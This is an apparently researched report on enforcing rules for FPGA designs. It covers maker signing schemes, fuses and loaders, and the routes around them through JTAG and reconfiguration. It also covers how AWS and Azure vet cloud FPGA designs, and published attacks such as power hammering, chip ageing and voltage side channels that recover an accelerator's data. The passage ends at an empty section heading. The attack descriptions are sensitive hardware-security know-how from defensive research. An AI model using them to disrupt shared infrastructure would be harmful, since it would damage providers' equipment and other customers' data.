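Zynq's two key slots can't be used to require two signatures, because the image selects one slot and the boot ROM checks only that key. None of the fuse settings that AMD lists makes the chip check both. Altera has a fuse that requires both its own signature and the customer's, but on the Secure Device Manager's firmware rather than on designs. A future FPGA could apply the same double check to designs.

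On existing Zynq chips, a maker-signed loader could perform the second check in software. It would need a protected place to store the hash of the customer's key, and the obvious place is the 256 fuses that AMD leaves for the user. A 256-bit hash would fill them. But the enhanced method uses the same fuses to revoke secondary keys, so the maker would have to give up that method or store a shortened hash.

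Encryption could also give both parties a veto. Blowing one Zynq fuse permanently limits the chip to booting images encrypted with the AES key in its fuses. If the customer chose that key and AMD's hash filled the signature slots, an image would need both AMD's signature and the customer's encryption. But Zynq checks the signature before it decrypts the image, so AMD would have to sign the encrypted file. To know that the file contained the design it had inspected, AMD would have to hold the customer's key or do the encryption itself.

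AMD and its customers could divide the signing more simply by using the two levels of keys already on Zynq. AMD could hold the primary key and use it to sign each customer's secondary key, which the customer would then use to sign its own designs. AMD could also give each customer a different secondary key ID and write that ID into the chips it sold to them, so that a key issued to one customer would fail on another customer's chips.

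If AMD issued a certificate to each company instead of signing every design, it would have much less work, but it would never see the designs. The requirement would become a licence for customers. AMD could refuse the licence to a buyer it distrusted and try to withdraw it after an abuse, but a licensed customer could still load a forbidden circuit on its first day.

### The maker signs only the loader

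The maker could also sign only a loader that enforces rules about designs. It might release a few versions a year, instead of signing a new file each time an engineer changed a circuit.

The loader could easily check whether a design has a valid signature, is on a list of withdrawn designs, or is meant for this particular chip, but it could not realistically work out what the circuit does. On Zynq, the first-stage loader runs in 256 kilobytes of on-chip memory, while the bitstream for a mid-sized device is about 26 megabytes. Someone would therefore have to examine the design beforehand on a larger computer and attach an approval for the loader to verify.

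The advantage is flexibility. The loader could accept approvals from several inspectors, such as the maker, a government laboratory and an accredited private company. It could also carry a list of withdrawn hashes to block one bad design without revoking a key that had signed thousands of good ones. But a customer could keep using an old loader with an old list. To prevent that, the maker would have to revoke the secondary key that signed the old loader, which would use up one of the 32 key ID changes Zynq allows on each chip.

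Customers would also lose some control over their own software. Foundries.io, for example, would have to give up its open-source loader or submit it for signing, and the maker would have to check every version for code that bypassed the rules.

Versal suits this arrangement better than Zynq because Versal's loader keeps running and, according to AMD's *Security*, secures the loading of the remaining firmware and software. AMD already writes this loader, so many customers would notice little change unless they tried to load something forbidden.

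### The maker's software refuses to produce the bitstream

In the last arrangement, the maker could program its design software to stop before producing a bitstream if it found a forbidden circuit. This needs no signature or fuse.

AMD's design software, Vivado, already does something like this. It won't produce a bitstream if the design includes a licensed circuit block that the customer hasn't paid for, and circuits built under some evaluation licences stop working after a few hours. It also blocks designs with certain errors, such as a combinational loop, in which logic feeds its output back to its own input without passing through a clocked register. An engineer who wants such a loop can override that check with a command.

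Customers run this software on computers they control, so they could keep a version from before the rule or modify a new one to skip the check. They could also avoid the software altogether by using open-source tools. Volunteers have worked out the bitstream format of several FPGA families, and these tools can now produce working bitstreams for the Artix-7, the chip on the Harvard lab's $300 board.

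Software that refused prohibited designs would still stop people who didn't know they were breaking a rule or weren't willing to put much effort into it. It would cost the maker little, and the design could stay on the customer's computer. The maker could strengthen this control by moving the final step to its own servers, where customers would upload a netlist and receive a bitstream. But a chip that accepts any bitstream would still accept one from another tool. Only a check on the chip could prevent that, and that check would again involve the maker's key.

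### Routes around the check

Each arrangement would have to cover more than the normal start-up.

| Route | Maker's key in the fuses | Maker and customer both sign | Maker-signed loader | Software refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot | Maker must fill every key slot and control the loader | Needs a new chip, or a loader that makes the second check | Boot ROM checks the loader, and the loader checks the design | The chip accepts a bitstream from any tool |
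| Debug port | Maker must close or restrict it | The same, with the customer's key needed for any exception | Must not let anyone bypass the loader | Stays open |
| Reconfiguration while running | Every program that can load a design must check for the maker's signature | Every such program must check both signatures | The loader must control all later changes | New parts of a design need a check in the software too |
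| Chips already sold | Covered only if the owner writes the maker's key | Covered only if the owner installs both checks | Covered only if the owner locks the chip to the new loader | Covered only while the owner uses the new software |
| Other makers' chips | Each maker needs its own keys and signing service | Each maker also needs a double check | Each maker needs a protected loader | Each maker must change its tools, and open-source tools remain |

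The debug port, usually called JTAG, is a set of pins that lets an engineer load programs and examine the chip. AMD's *Zynq User-Configurable PS eFUSE Parameters* says of the older Zynq-7000 family that, once RSA is compulsory, every boot must use it "apart from JTAG". On Zynq UltraScale+, starting a signed image disables JTAG even if nobody has written a JTAG fuse, but according to the Foundries.io walkthrough, a build option in the open-source loader switches the port back on. To keep it off, the maker would have to refuse to sign loaders with that option, or write the fuse that disables JTAG permanently. Writing the fuse would also take away honest engineers' main tool for finding faults in a broken board.

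Reconfiguration while running is harder to prevent, because some designs need it. AMD's FPGAs have an internal configuration port through which a running circuit can replace other parts of the FPGA. A customer could submit a harmless design that used this port, get it signed, and later load a forbidden circuit through the port. An inspector would have to reject designs that use the port or make sure that those designs run an approved check on every new part.

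A maker can't impose a new requirement on chips customers already own unless those customers cooperate. It could in principle distribute a software update that wrote its key into an empty slot without asking, but to the customer, this would look much like the ransom attack that AMD warned about in 2022. The update also wouldn't work on a chip whose owner had filled and locked both slots. Customers who expected a requirement could buy unlocked chips in advance or fill the slots themselves.

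Other makers could not simply copy AMD's scheme, because their chips differ too much from AMD's. Many Microchip FPGAs keep their design in flash memory when the power goes off, so a check would have to happen when someone writes a new design rather than at every start. A maker that controlled such a chip by holding its encryption key would have to encrypt each approved design as well as inspect it. A buyer could also turn to a maker in a country that had not adopted the rule.

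Even a perfectly enforced rule would depend on FPGA bitstream protection, which can fail. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in it, including the UltraScale authentication flaw that AMD disclosed in 2024.

### How many designs would the maker have to sign?

Engineers rarely get a circuit right the first time. They build it, try it on a board, find a fault and build it again, so a maker that had to approve every design would also have to approve the failed attempts.

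Suppose a maker's customers employ 10,000 active designers, and each tries two new builds a day on a real chip, 250 days a year. These are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not industry figures. They give 20,000 builds a day and 5 million a year. If the maker also needs people to review designs, suppose each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews.

| What the maker does | Work per day | What it needs |
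|---|---|---|
| Checks every build automatically, for 2 minutes each | 667 machine-hours | About 28 machines running day and night |
| Has a person review every build, for 10 minutes each | 3,333 hours | About 556 reviewers |
| Checks every build automatically and sends 1% to a person for an hour | 200 hours of review | About 33 reviewers, plus the machines |
| Has a person review only finished versions, four per designer a year, for 6 hours each | 960 hours | 160 reviewers |

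The number of reviewers rises in proportion to the number of designers, so 100,000 designers would require about 5,560 reviewers for the ten-minute check. Ten minutes is very little time to check a circuit with hundreds of thousands of elements.

An ordinary server could handle the signing itself. With 20,000 builds spread over an eight-hour day, the maker would sign one about every 1.4 seconds. The hash-based signatures on newer Versal chips would need more planning, because a single tree with 20 levels provides about a million signatures and would last 52 working days at this rate. The maker would have to join several trees together.

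Withdrawing a signature would be clumsier. Even if the maker divided a year's 5 million designs evenly among 256 secondary keys, revoking one key would invalidate about 19,500 designs, though many would be abandoned test builds.

At these numbers, automatic checking is practical and human review of every build is implausible. The result therefore depends on how well the automatic check works, and people would still need to settle disputes even if it worked well. If it wrongly rejected 1% of harmless builds, designers would have to wait for someone to correct the mistake about 200 times a day. Under the licensing arrangement, in which the maker signs customers' secondary keys, 5,000 customers renewing once a year would need only 20 certificates a day.

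### Development boards and urgent fixes

Checking only finished versions would save most of this work, but engineers would still need somewhere to run the unfinished ones. The maker could sell unlocked development boards for this, but anyone could buy them. The Harvard lab ran its TPU-like design on the kind of board this exemption would cover, and larger development boards contain some of the most powerful FPGAs on the market.

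A narrower exemption could use the identification number that AMD writes into each chip at the factory. The maker would issue a development certificate listing, say, 20 boards, and the maker's loader would accept unreviewed designs only on those boards. The maker could record who held each certificate and refuse to issue hundreds of them to an unknown company. A developer could still run anything on the 20 boards, but couldn't quietly build a large cluster.

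The loader could also stop an unreviewed design after a few hours, much as evaluation licences do. A training or inference job could save its progress and restart, so the time limit would inconvenience its users more than it would stop them. The limit would also interfere with legitimate tests, since some faults appear only after a circuit has run for several days.

Maker review could also delay urgent fixes. Suppose a company finds a flaw in its FPGA design that lets attackers into telephone equipment. It can correct the design in a day, but if the maker takes a week to review the change, the equipment stays exposed for another week. The maker could sign the fix at once and review it afterwards, perhaps limiting how often each customer could ask for this. If the later review found a forbidden circuit, the maker would face the revocation problem again, and the customer who had loaded the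 circuit would have little reason to help.

If the maker's signing service stopped working, no customer could load a new design until it returned. Chips would keep running the designs they already had, because checking a signature needs no connection to the maker. A second signing site would reduce the risk of an outage, but it would also add another place from which someone could steal the keys.

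### If the maker loses its key or goes out of business

If a maker lost its only copy of the primary private key, it could no longer authorise new secondary keys. Existing secondary keys would still work, so the maker could continue signing for a time and move customers to the spare primary key. If a thief stole the key, both the maker and the thief could sign.

A stolen key would do far more damage under a maker-signature requirement than it does now. Today each customer has its own keys, so a theft exposes that customer's products. One key held by the maker could control millions of chips belonging to thousands of customers. The maker could limit the damage by using different keys for different product lines or production batches, and could keep the primary keys in tamper-resistant machines that require several employees to act together.

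Revoking a stolen key would work badly because the chip's owner might welcome the theft. An owner who protects their own products wants to revoke a stolen key as soon as possible, but one who wants to run a forbidden design would prefer to keep it valid. The maker could release a loader that revoked the old key the first time it ran, but the owner could decline to install it.

The chips also have few spare keys. Zynq has room for one spare. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) explains that a Versal owner can revoke two of the three primary keys, but if the third is revoked, the chip can no longer boot. The UltraScale FPGAs without Arm cores have no spare slot, so the damage from a key theft would be permanent.

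A maker might also go out of business or stop supporting an old product. FPGA makers change owners within the lifetime of their products. Intel bought Altera in 2015 and sold a majority stake in 2025, while AMD bought Xilinx in 2022. Each new owner would have to take over the keys, the records and the duty to sign.

If the maker closed and nobody took over its signing, customers would own chips that still ran their old designs but could never load corrected ones. The maker couldn't unlock the chips before closing, because the fuses can't be reset. It could publish its private key, but then attackers as well as owners could sign designs. It would be safer to sign a secondary key for each remaining customer, with an ID that matched only that customer's chips. A company that failed suddenly might not have time for this, so the maker would need to give a trusted third party a copy of the primary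 key at the beginning. That third party could then approve designs for every chip the maker had sold.

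## How do cloud providers check a customer's FPGA design?

A cloud provider keeps its FPGAs in its own data centres and rents out access to them. It never sells the chips, so it doesn't need to write its own key into them. The best-documented service is from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which introduced its first FPGA machines, called F1, in 2016 and later added a second generation, F2.

*Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) divides the protection on F1 into four layers. AWS inspects the design, generates the bitstream itself, lets customers load it only through its own interface, and monitors power and temperature while the circuit runs. F2 has a version of each layer.

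### From the customer's computer to the FPGA

Suppose a company wants to rent an F2 machine to run a circuit that multiplies matrices for an AI model. AWS uses one part of each FPGA for the shell, a fixed circuit that handles all outside connections, including the PCIe connection to the server. The company's circuit goes into the other part and can reach the outside world only through the shell. The Small Shell version leaves 88% of the FPGA's resources to the customer.

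The company's engineers write source code and run AMD's Vivado software to get a placed and routed netlist, as they would for a chip of their own. They can do this in their own office or on a rented computer, and AWS estimates that it takes 30 to 90 minutes for its example designs. AWS's build script then saves a design checkpoint and packs it with a manifest, a short text file describing the design. The script encrypts the checkpoint by default, but AWS must still be able to read the design to process it.

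AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* sets out the rest of the process:

1. The company uploads the package to Amazon's storage service and runs a command called create-fpga-image.
2. AWS checks the package and the design.
3. If they pass, AWS generates the bitstream and turns it into an Amazon FPGA Image (AFI), which is compiled, encrypted and signed. This can take hours for a large design.
4. AWS keeps the image and gives the company two ID numbers, one for managing the image in a particular region and one for loading it anywhere.
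5. The company rents an F2 machine and runs a loading command with the second ID. AWS then puts the image on the FPGA.

The customer never handles the bitstream, so it can't alter the design between inspection and loading. AWS does not explain in the guide which part of its system checks the signature, or whether the FPGA's own fuses play any role. The fuses may not need to, because the loading command only sends a request. According to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*, the command passes messages to AWS over a separate management connection that customers' programs should leave alone.

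AWS stores each image under its own ID, which makes it easier to withdraw a single design. A customer can delete one image without affecting the others, whereas revoking a secondary key on a Zynq chip invalidates every design signed with that key. Deletion prevents new loads but does not stop a circuit that is already running. Even after the customer deletes the last copy, the image can still be loaded in a region until its global ID is gone from there, which can take six hours. AWS describes deletion as something customers do, though it could presumably delete an image itself.

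Customers can also share an image with other accounts or make it public, so the person who runs a design may not be the one who submitted it for inspection, and may know little about what it contains.

### What stops a design

AWS starts with routine checks of the submitted package. It computes a hash of the checkpoint and compares it with the hash the customer submitted. The customer's own computer produces both the checkpoint and the submitted hash, so this check can catch a damaged upload but not a dishonest customer. AWS also rejects a package that specifies an invalid or outdated shell version or an unsupported clock configuration.

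Other checks protect the shell. The checkpoint contains a copy of the shell and the customer's circuit, so AWS can verify that the customer hasn't changed the shell. According to La and colleagues, AWS also checked F1 designs for unfinished connections, because a malicious design might use one to tap into the shell.

On F2, AWS refuses any design that contains one of 15 named primitives, the ready-made components built into the chip. Several of them would let a customer bypass AWS's control over loading designs. For example, ICAP_TOP and ICAP_BOT give a running circuit access to the internal configuration port, MCAP allows configuration over PCIe, and MASTER_JTAG and the four BSCAN primitives connect to the debug port. Refusing these designs closes two of the routes around a maker's signature. For debugging, engineers can instead use a virtual JTAG connection that AWS provides.

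Among the other forbidden primitives, DNA_PORT reads the chip's factory-written identification number, EFUSE_USR reads the user fuses, and SYSMON reads the temperature and voltage sensors. AWS says the whole list is meant to keep the platform stable and customers' workloads reliable, and that it follows an advisory from AMD.

AWS also refuses combinational loops. The simplest one is an inverter whose output feeds its own input. If the output is 1, the input becomes 1, so the output changes to 0, and then back to 1 in the same way. No clock limits the loop's speed, so it can switch several billion times a second, whereas ordinary FPGA designs run at a few hundred million clock ticks a second. Every switch uses energy, so a customer who filled the chip with these loops could use them for power hammering. A loop's speed also varies with temperature and voltage, so a customer could use it as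 a hidden sensor.

The ban applies even to loops that should never form. In *Combinatorial Loop*, a question on AWS's support forum, DjordjeM described a design in which a stored value determined how several look-up tables connected to each other. Some values would have created a loop, but the design never used them. DjordjeM asked whether F1 let customers set Vivado to ignore the problem, as they could on a local board. AWS staff replied that it didn't. Vivado checks the netlist for any possible loop and can't determine which values the circuit will use, and a stray event could also flip a stored bit and complete the loop. They suggested breaking the loop with a register.

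Most of these circuit checks come from AMD's software, Vivado. La and colleagues counted more than 5,000 design rule checks in the 2019 version that can stop Vivado from generating a bitstream, but only three of them detect combinational loops. The provider can change the severity of many of these rules, so it partly decides which violations block a design. AMD wrote the rules mainly to catch engineers' mistakes, and La and colleagues got several kinds of harmful circuit past them.

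### What only produces a report

La and colleagues found that when an F1 design had problems with timing, input and output, or estimated power, the problems produced only reports, and AWS still generated the image. A timing problem means a signal may not reach the next register before the clock ticks, so the register may store the wrong bit.

F2 also accepts designs with timing problems. The build script adds the word VIOLATED to the checkpoint's name and warns that the design may not work, but still packs the checkpoint for submission. AWS advises customers to use the resulting image only for testing. This leniency makes sense if the aim is to protect AWS, because a late signal usually spoils only the customer's own results. But it also lets a customer run a circuit too fast on purpose, and the resulting errors can reveal changes in voltage or temperature.

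| Finding | What AWS does |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint doesn't match its hash | Refuses it |
| Invalid or outdated shell version | Refuses it |
| Unsupported clock configuration | Refuses it |
| Forbidden primitive | Refuses it on F2; F1 at least refused access to the chip's ID number |
| Combinational loop that Vivado detects | Refuses it |
| Signals too slow for the clock | Warns, but can still make an image |
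| Input or output problem | Only reported it on F1 |
| High estimated power | Only reported it on F1; both generations limit power while the circuit runs |

If the company's matrix multiplier reads the chip's temperature through SYSMON, AWS will refuse it. If the engineers remove that part and the new version misses its timing target, AWS can still make an image, and the company will have to check for itself whether the results are correct.

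### Limits while the circuit runs

F1 gave a power warning at 85 watts and stopped the customer's clocks at about 105 watts, according to tests by La and colleagues. If the chip reached 125°C, it shut down almost entirely and lost its connection to the server. F2 also disables the clocks it supplies to a design that draws too much power, but AWS has not published the threshold and still lists its guide to the subject as "coming soon".

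These limits work best against circuits that use too much power by accident. The sensors on F1's chips take at most one reading every 5 microseconds. A circuit built for power hammering can reach its full power draw in a few nanoseconds, about a thousand times faster. La and colleagues therefore treat inspection as the main defence and monitoring as a backup.

AWS avoids some other dangers by renting each FPGA to only one customer at a time. La and colleagues found in 2021 that no major cloud company let customers share an FPGA, and *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) reports that this is still true of AWS. The FPGA may still share a power supply or cooling system with other customers' machines, so a sudden voltage drop could affect them too.

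### From F1 to F2

F1 should no longer be running. Illumina, whose DNA-analysis software uses AWS's FPGAs, gave F1's last day as 20 December 2025 in its notice *F2 Support on BioInsight Platform Core*. Under AWS's own retirement notice, only recent F1 customers could start F1 machines until then.

AWS put F2 on general sale in December 2024 (*Amazon EC2 F2 instances, featuring up to 8 FPGAs, are generally available*, 2024) and extended it to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). Each machine has up to eight AMD VU47P FPGAs (AWS, *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*), each with 16 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which F1's FPGAs lacked. This memory makes F2 more suitable than F1 for AI models, which often need fast access to a lot of data.

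The process for submitting designs hardly changed from F1 to F2, but AWS now explains its refusals better. On F1, AWS reported combinational loops under a catch-all error. F2 has a separate error for unsupported logic, with the forbidden primitives listed beneath it. AWS has also dropped the F1 error for unencrypted checkpoints, and customers can now turn encryption off when they build a design. The longer list of errors doesn't prove that the inspection became stricter, because AWS may have enforced some of these rules on F1 without listing them.

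Approved designs also had to go through the process again when the chip changed, because a bitstream for F1's chip doesn't work on F2's. Illumina released new versions of its software for the move and made the upgrade mandatory. Pillai, Powers and colleagues processed 11 DNA samples on both generations in *Evaluating next‑generation cloud compute for large‑scale genomic processing*, a comparison by AWS, Illumina and the drug company AstraZeneca. F2 took up to about 60% less time, and the results were identical in the five samples whose outputs they compared in detail. By retiring its old machines, a provider can bring every customer under its current rules within about a year, although the purpose here was better hardware.

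### Azure's attestation service

Microsoft rents out FPGAs through the NP series of machines on Azure, its cloud service. Each machine has one to four AMD Alveo U250 cards. Customers have to submit their designs to an "attestation service", where Microsoft checks the netlist and produces the bitstream. This differs from the usual meaning of attestation in AI governance, which is that a chip proves something about its own state.

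Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* (about 2022) describes how Azure checks a design. The customer asks Microsoft to authorise its account, then builds a file containing a netlist instead of a bitstream, uploads it to Azure's storage, and gives the service temporary permission to read from and write to that storage. The service copies the netlist and runs three validation phases in parallel. If the design passes, the service returns log files, the bitstream, and a file giving the location of Microsoft's own stored copy of the bitstream. If it fails, the customer gets an error file showing which step failed.

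Customers load the design with the small file, which makes Azure put the stored copy on the card. They can see the bitstream, unlike on AWS, but they can't manage the card. A U250 in a customer's own server has two connections, one for managing the card and one for using the circuit on it. On Azure, the customer's machine has only the connection for using the circuit, and Microsoft loads the fixed part of the design automatically.

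Azure's service took about 30 minutes for a 300-megabyte netlist and an hour for one of 1.6 gigabytes. This is much longer than the two minutes per build assumed earlier for an FPGA maker's automatic checks. If each of the 20,000 daily builds in that example took one machine 30 minutes, the maker would need about 417 machines running day and night instead of 28, or 833 if each took an hour. A large manufacturer could afford that, but engineers used to loading a new build as soon as it was ready would notice the wait. Azure's times also include generating the bitstream, which engineers who own the chip already have to do themselves.

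Updates to AMD's tools can also affect which designs pass. When Microsoft moved to the 2021 tools, it warned that a new design rule might block some designs that had worked before. For the next change, in 2022, it promised that approved designs would keep working. Unless the provider withdraws old approvals, a stricter rule affects only new submissions.

#### The rule against network ports

Microsoft's service also checks the netlist for connections to the rented card's QSFP ports, the sockets for high-speed network cables, and refuses any design that has them. The ports let a circuit exchange data with other equipment without going through the server. This rule differs from the ban on combinational loops because using a network port is normal and electrically harmless.

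Microsoft does not give a reason on the page that states the rule. The most likely reason is that a direct cable connection would bypass Azure's controls on customers' network traffic. The rule would also prevent customers from linking several cards directly into a larger computer, though nothing suggests that Microsoft had AI in mind.

For AI governance, this is the closest either company's published checks come to a rule about what a design may do. It is easy to enforce because each port is a fixed part of the chip, so the service only has to check whether the design connects to it. The rule doesn't depend on what data would travel through the port, so a video company and an AI company would get the same refusal.

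#### Retirement in 2027

Microsoft plans to retire the NP series on 31 May 2027, after which any remaining machines will stop working. It stopped selling new one- and three-year reservations on 2 April 2026. It suggests three replacements, all of which use Nvidia GPUs. One is for demanding AI training and simulation, one is for AI training and large batches of inference, and one is for real-time inference and video. The retirement notice doesn't cover the FPGAs Microsoft uses for its own purposes in Azure's data centres.

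After that date, AWS may be the only one of the two that still inspects designs for paying customers. Cloud vetting is therefore in use but becoming less common, and a regulator who wants to learn from Azure's service would do well to ask Microsoft for its records before the service closes.

### Alibaba and Huawei

La and colleagues reported in 2021 that Alibaba, Huawei and Nimbix, a smaller American provider, rented out the same FPGA as F1. All three used AMD's design rule checks and had a security system equivalent to AWS's. The providers had bought the same chip and software, so their checks had the same gaps.

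That account is five years old, and AWS has since replaced its FPGA machines. It is good evidence that Chinese providers had adopted cloud vetting by 2021, but not that Alibaba or Huawei still offers FPGA machines or applies the same checks. Anyone planning a rule that depends on their cooperation would need to check whether they still do both.

### What the checks protect

Nearly every check protects one of three things. The first is the provider's equipment, because power hammering can crash an FPGA and might damage it. Short circuits inside the FPGA are a related danger. Each one draws only a few thousandths of an ampere, but La and colleagues note that an attacker could create hundreds of thousands of them by editing a bitstream. AWS prevents this by generating the bitstream itself, and La and colleagues found no way around this safeguard.

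The shell also needs protection, because it carries all traffic between the FPGA and the rest of the data centre. A customer who could alter it might reach parts of the system that AWS keeps private. A customer could also affect others through shared power and cooling, or by crashing a machine and making it unavailable to the next renter. Less importantly, AWS hides the chip's identification number so that customers can't easily tell which physical FPGA they have been given or work out how AWS distributes its machines.

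None of the published checks covers the purpose of a computation. *create-fpga-image*, AWS's official reference for the submission command, lists options including a name, a description and tags, but none for the design's purpose. The customer can write anything in the description. The errors AWS lists for F2 concern files, permissions, settings and circuit structure. Even Azure's rule against network ports applies regardless of what the customer wants to compute.

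AWS advertises its FPGAs for genomics, video and data analysis, and Microsoft lists machine learning inference first among the uses of its NP machines. The company with the matrix multiplier would be the kind of customer Microsoft wanted. A provider's terms of use could still prohibit certain work, but a design that broke them would pass these checks if its wiring was acceptable.

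## How well do the checks catch harmful circuits?

Cloud providers inspect designs mainly to prevent electrical harm, so the fairest test of their checks is how often they catch circuits that cause it. Researchers ran this test on AWS machines in 2020. Several groups have also built scanners to find harmful circuits that the standard checks miss, and these scanners have worked well on small test sets.

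### Why fast switching is dangerous

A wire on a chip uses most of its energy when its signal changes. The power supply has to charge the wire to raise it from 0 to 1, and the charge drains away when the wire goes back to 0. The power this takes is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is the wire's capacitance, or how much charge it needs per volt, V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of times per second that the wire goes from 0 to 1 and back.

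In an ordinary design, the clock keeps the switching frequency, f, low. Xilinx's power estimator assumes by default that a signal changes on 12.5% of clock ticks, according to La and colleagues. With a clock that ticks 300 million times a second, that makes 37.5 million changes a second, or about 19 million full cycles. A self-oscillating circuit, such as a combinational loop, switches without a clock. *How to render cloud FPGAs useless* (2025), a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress in Germany, describes oscillators that complete 6 billion cycles a second. A wire carrying that signal would use about 320 times as much power as the same wire in the ordinary design.

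One oscillator does no harm, but a large cloud FPGA has over a million look-up tables, and a design can repeat the circuit across the whole chip. According to the talk, such a design could theoretically draw up to around 20 kilowatts, about 200 times what a cloud FPGA normally uses. No server could supply that much power to one chip, and protective circuits would usually trip first.

The more realistic danger is a drop in voltage. When a circuit suddenly draws more current, the voltage on the chip falls before the power supply can compensate. Logic runs more slowly at a lower voltage, so signals arrive late and registers store the wrong bits. A small drop might corrupt one calculation, and a large one can crash the chip.

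### How voltage can reveal a neighbour's data

Every circuit changes the voltage slightly as it works, and another circuit on the same chip can detect those changes because its speed varies with the voltage. Etim and colleagues used this to recover images from an AI accelerator that ran the first layer of an image-recognition network on a small laboratory board. The accelerator's power use depended on how many 1 bits each pixel value contained, so every image affected the voltage.

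The attacker's circuit recorded these traces from a separate part of the FPGA, and software turned them into colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. A machine-learning model supplied the colours and some of the detail, so the pictures look better than the recovered data alone would allow. The researchers had also isolated the first layer and measured it under favourable conditions, so the experiment shows that the data leaks, but not how well the attack would work against a full network on a busy machine. They tried altering the pixel values slightly as a defence, but this reduced the accuracy of the victim's network more than the attacker's.

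The attack requires two customers on one chip at the same time, which AWS does not allow. Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues explain in *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) that commercial providers avoid dividing a chip among customers because of security and privacy concerns. Renting out whole FPGAs wastes capacity when a customer needs only a small part of the chip, so providers have a commercial reason to want scanners good enough to make sharing safe.

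### The experiment on AWS's F1 machines

La and colleagues ran their experiment in April 2020, with AWS's permission. They first measured how much power nine kinds of harmful circuit could waste on their own card, which had the same FPGA as F1. They used about a tenth of the chip and scaled the results up to the area available to an F1 customer. The estimates ranged from 25 watts to 2,721 watts, and three of the nine circuits were too weak to crash a machine without amplification.

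All nine harmful circuits passed AWS's inspection. Some contained loops that AMD's design rule checks missed because the checks did not trace signals through every kind of component. Others created bursts of extra switching, which the checks did not test for.

La and colleagues then tested AWS's power limits by running a circuit on F1 that increased its own power by 0.4 watts every second. AWS issued a warning at 85 watts and stopped the customer's clocks at 105 watts, but the circuit didn't depend on those clocks, so its power kept rising. At about 134 watts, roughly two minutes after the warning, the connection to the machine froze, possibly because the FPGA had overheated and shut itself down. These figures are approximate because the researchers had no power meter in Amazon's data centre and worked them out from the elapsed time.

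For the main test, La and colleagues crashed machines by raising the power much faster. They needed to know whether AWS later gave them the same FPGA again, but AWS hides the chips' identification numbers, so they recognised each chip by small differences in speed that arise during manufacturing. In five trial runs without a crash, they got the same FPGA back every time, in under five minutes. In 96 runs with a crash, they waited about an hour on average before they could start another machine, and they never got a crashed FPGA back in less than about 52 minutes. The delays varied so much that they suspected a person sometimes had to restart the equipment.

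La and colleagues estimated that 100 five-minute attacks on the smallest F1 machine would cost the attacker $14 and AWS $129 in lost rental. An attacker could also hide a harmful circuit in a useful design and offer it on AWS's marketplace, where other customers would pay to run it.

La and colleagues report two numbers inconsistently. They give the power that crashed the machines as 369 watts in the abstract but 396 watts in their account of the experiment. They also list 369 watts as the estimated power of the circuit they used, so one figure may have two digits swapped. They give the longest outage as over 200 hours in the abstract but 22 hours in the body. The 200 hours might be the time until a particular FPGA returned and the 22 hours the wait for any machine, but they describe no 200-hour outage in the body. In the CCC talk, which seems to describe the same attack, the power is given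 as 300 watts and most machines were unavailable for several hours. In all these accounts, the circuits used about three times the permitted power or more, and many FPGAs were unavailable for at least an hour.

La and colleagues kept power use well below what their strongest circuits could have drawn, to avoid damaging AWS's equipment. They also did not test whether the attack would disturb neighbouring machines through a shared power supply.

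### What AWS changed afterwards

La and colleagues published a free set of extra checks for AMD's software. These checks detect every oscillator they had tested on AWS. AWS does not appear to have said publicly whether it adopted the checks or made other changes because of the experiment.

AWS's later updates do not settle how well its checks catch harmful circuits. Version 2.2.1 of its FPGA development kit added error codes for "unsupported design logic", but the kit's change log, *Releases*, does not explain why. In *Silicon Heist*, Klix, Hahn and colleagues (2026) still found a gap in AWS's design checks on both F1 and F2.

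It is therefore unclear whether the nine circuits from 2020 would pass today. AWS could settle this by running them through F2's inspection and publishing the result. If the inspection rejected all nine, publishing that would reveal little to attackers.

### Damage without excessive power

A circuit can do harm without exceeding the power limit. The team behind the CCC talk built designs in its laboratory that concentrated 130 watts in less than 1% of a data-centre FPGA. These designs failed to burn out the chip, largely because most of an FPGA's transistors are idle at any moment, which keeps the busy ones apart. But in a few days of testing, with the cooling on and the power within the normal budget, some wires became up to 70% slower.

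This kind of ageing could ruin a rented FPGA without crashing it. The next customer's design might pass a timing check that assumes a healthy chip, then produce errors because a signal on one worn wire arrives late. A limit on total power would not detect the ageing, since the total stays normal. The talk recommends scanning designs, restricting some of the chip's resources, monitoring the chip while it runs and testing the health of each FPGA. A provider that tested every FPGA between customers could also work out which customer had damaged one.

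### Searching for known patterns

The simplest scanners look for structures that researchers already know to be harmful, such as combinational loops. A combinational loop is a path through the circuit that returns to its starting point without passing through a register. Legitimate designs also contain many loops, but theirs pass through registers. A counter, for example, stores its current value in a register and uses it to compute the next one. To find combinational loops, a scanner can treat the netlist as a graph of circuit elements joined by one-way connections, remove the registers, and search for any loop that remains.

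*MaliGNNoma* (Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scanner of this type by Krautter and colleagues, which reconstructs the netlist from a bitstream and searches it for patterns typical of attacks. The scanner works only for very simple FPGAs or a limited set of components. Its only warning sign for harmful circuits made from ordinary parts is a signal that drives an unusually large number of others. This is weak evidence, because harmless designs can have such signals too.

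FPGADefender, from the same group as the F1 experiment, covers AMD's UltraScale+ chips. It checks for loops through the components that AMD's rules didn't cover. It also checks for forbidden ports and wires, signals with very many destinations, and glitches, which are brief extra signal changes that occur when a gate's inputs arrive at slightly different times. When it reads a bitstream, it also looks for short circuits. Each check gives the design a score, and the provider sets the highest score it will accept.

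The original version was too slow for a cloud service. La and colleagues rewrote it in a faster programming language and used a more efficient method of finding loops, whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the netlist. They compared the two versions on three designs:

| Design | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| One oscillator on a nearly empty chip | 15 minutes | 40 seconds |
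| Ordinary design using about a third of the chip | Over 2.5 hours | 44 seconds |
| Large design filling the chip | Unfinished after 30 hours | 90 seconds |

The 90-second scan would fit within the two minutes per build assumed earlier for an FPGA maker's automatic checks, but this comparison covers only speed. La and colleagues do not report how often the scanner wrongly flags honest designs, though they warn that providers will have to keep updating it to catch new attacks and to avoid rejecting harmless work.

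### Harm from ordinary-looking circuits

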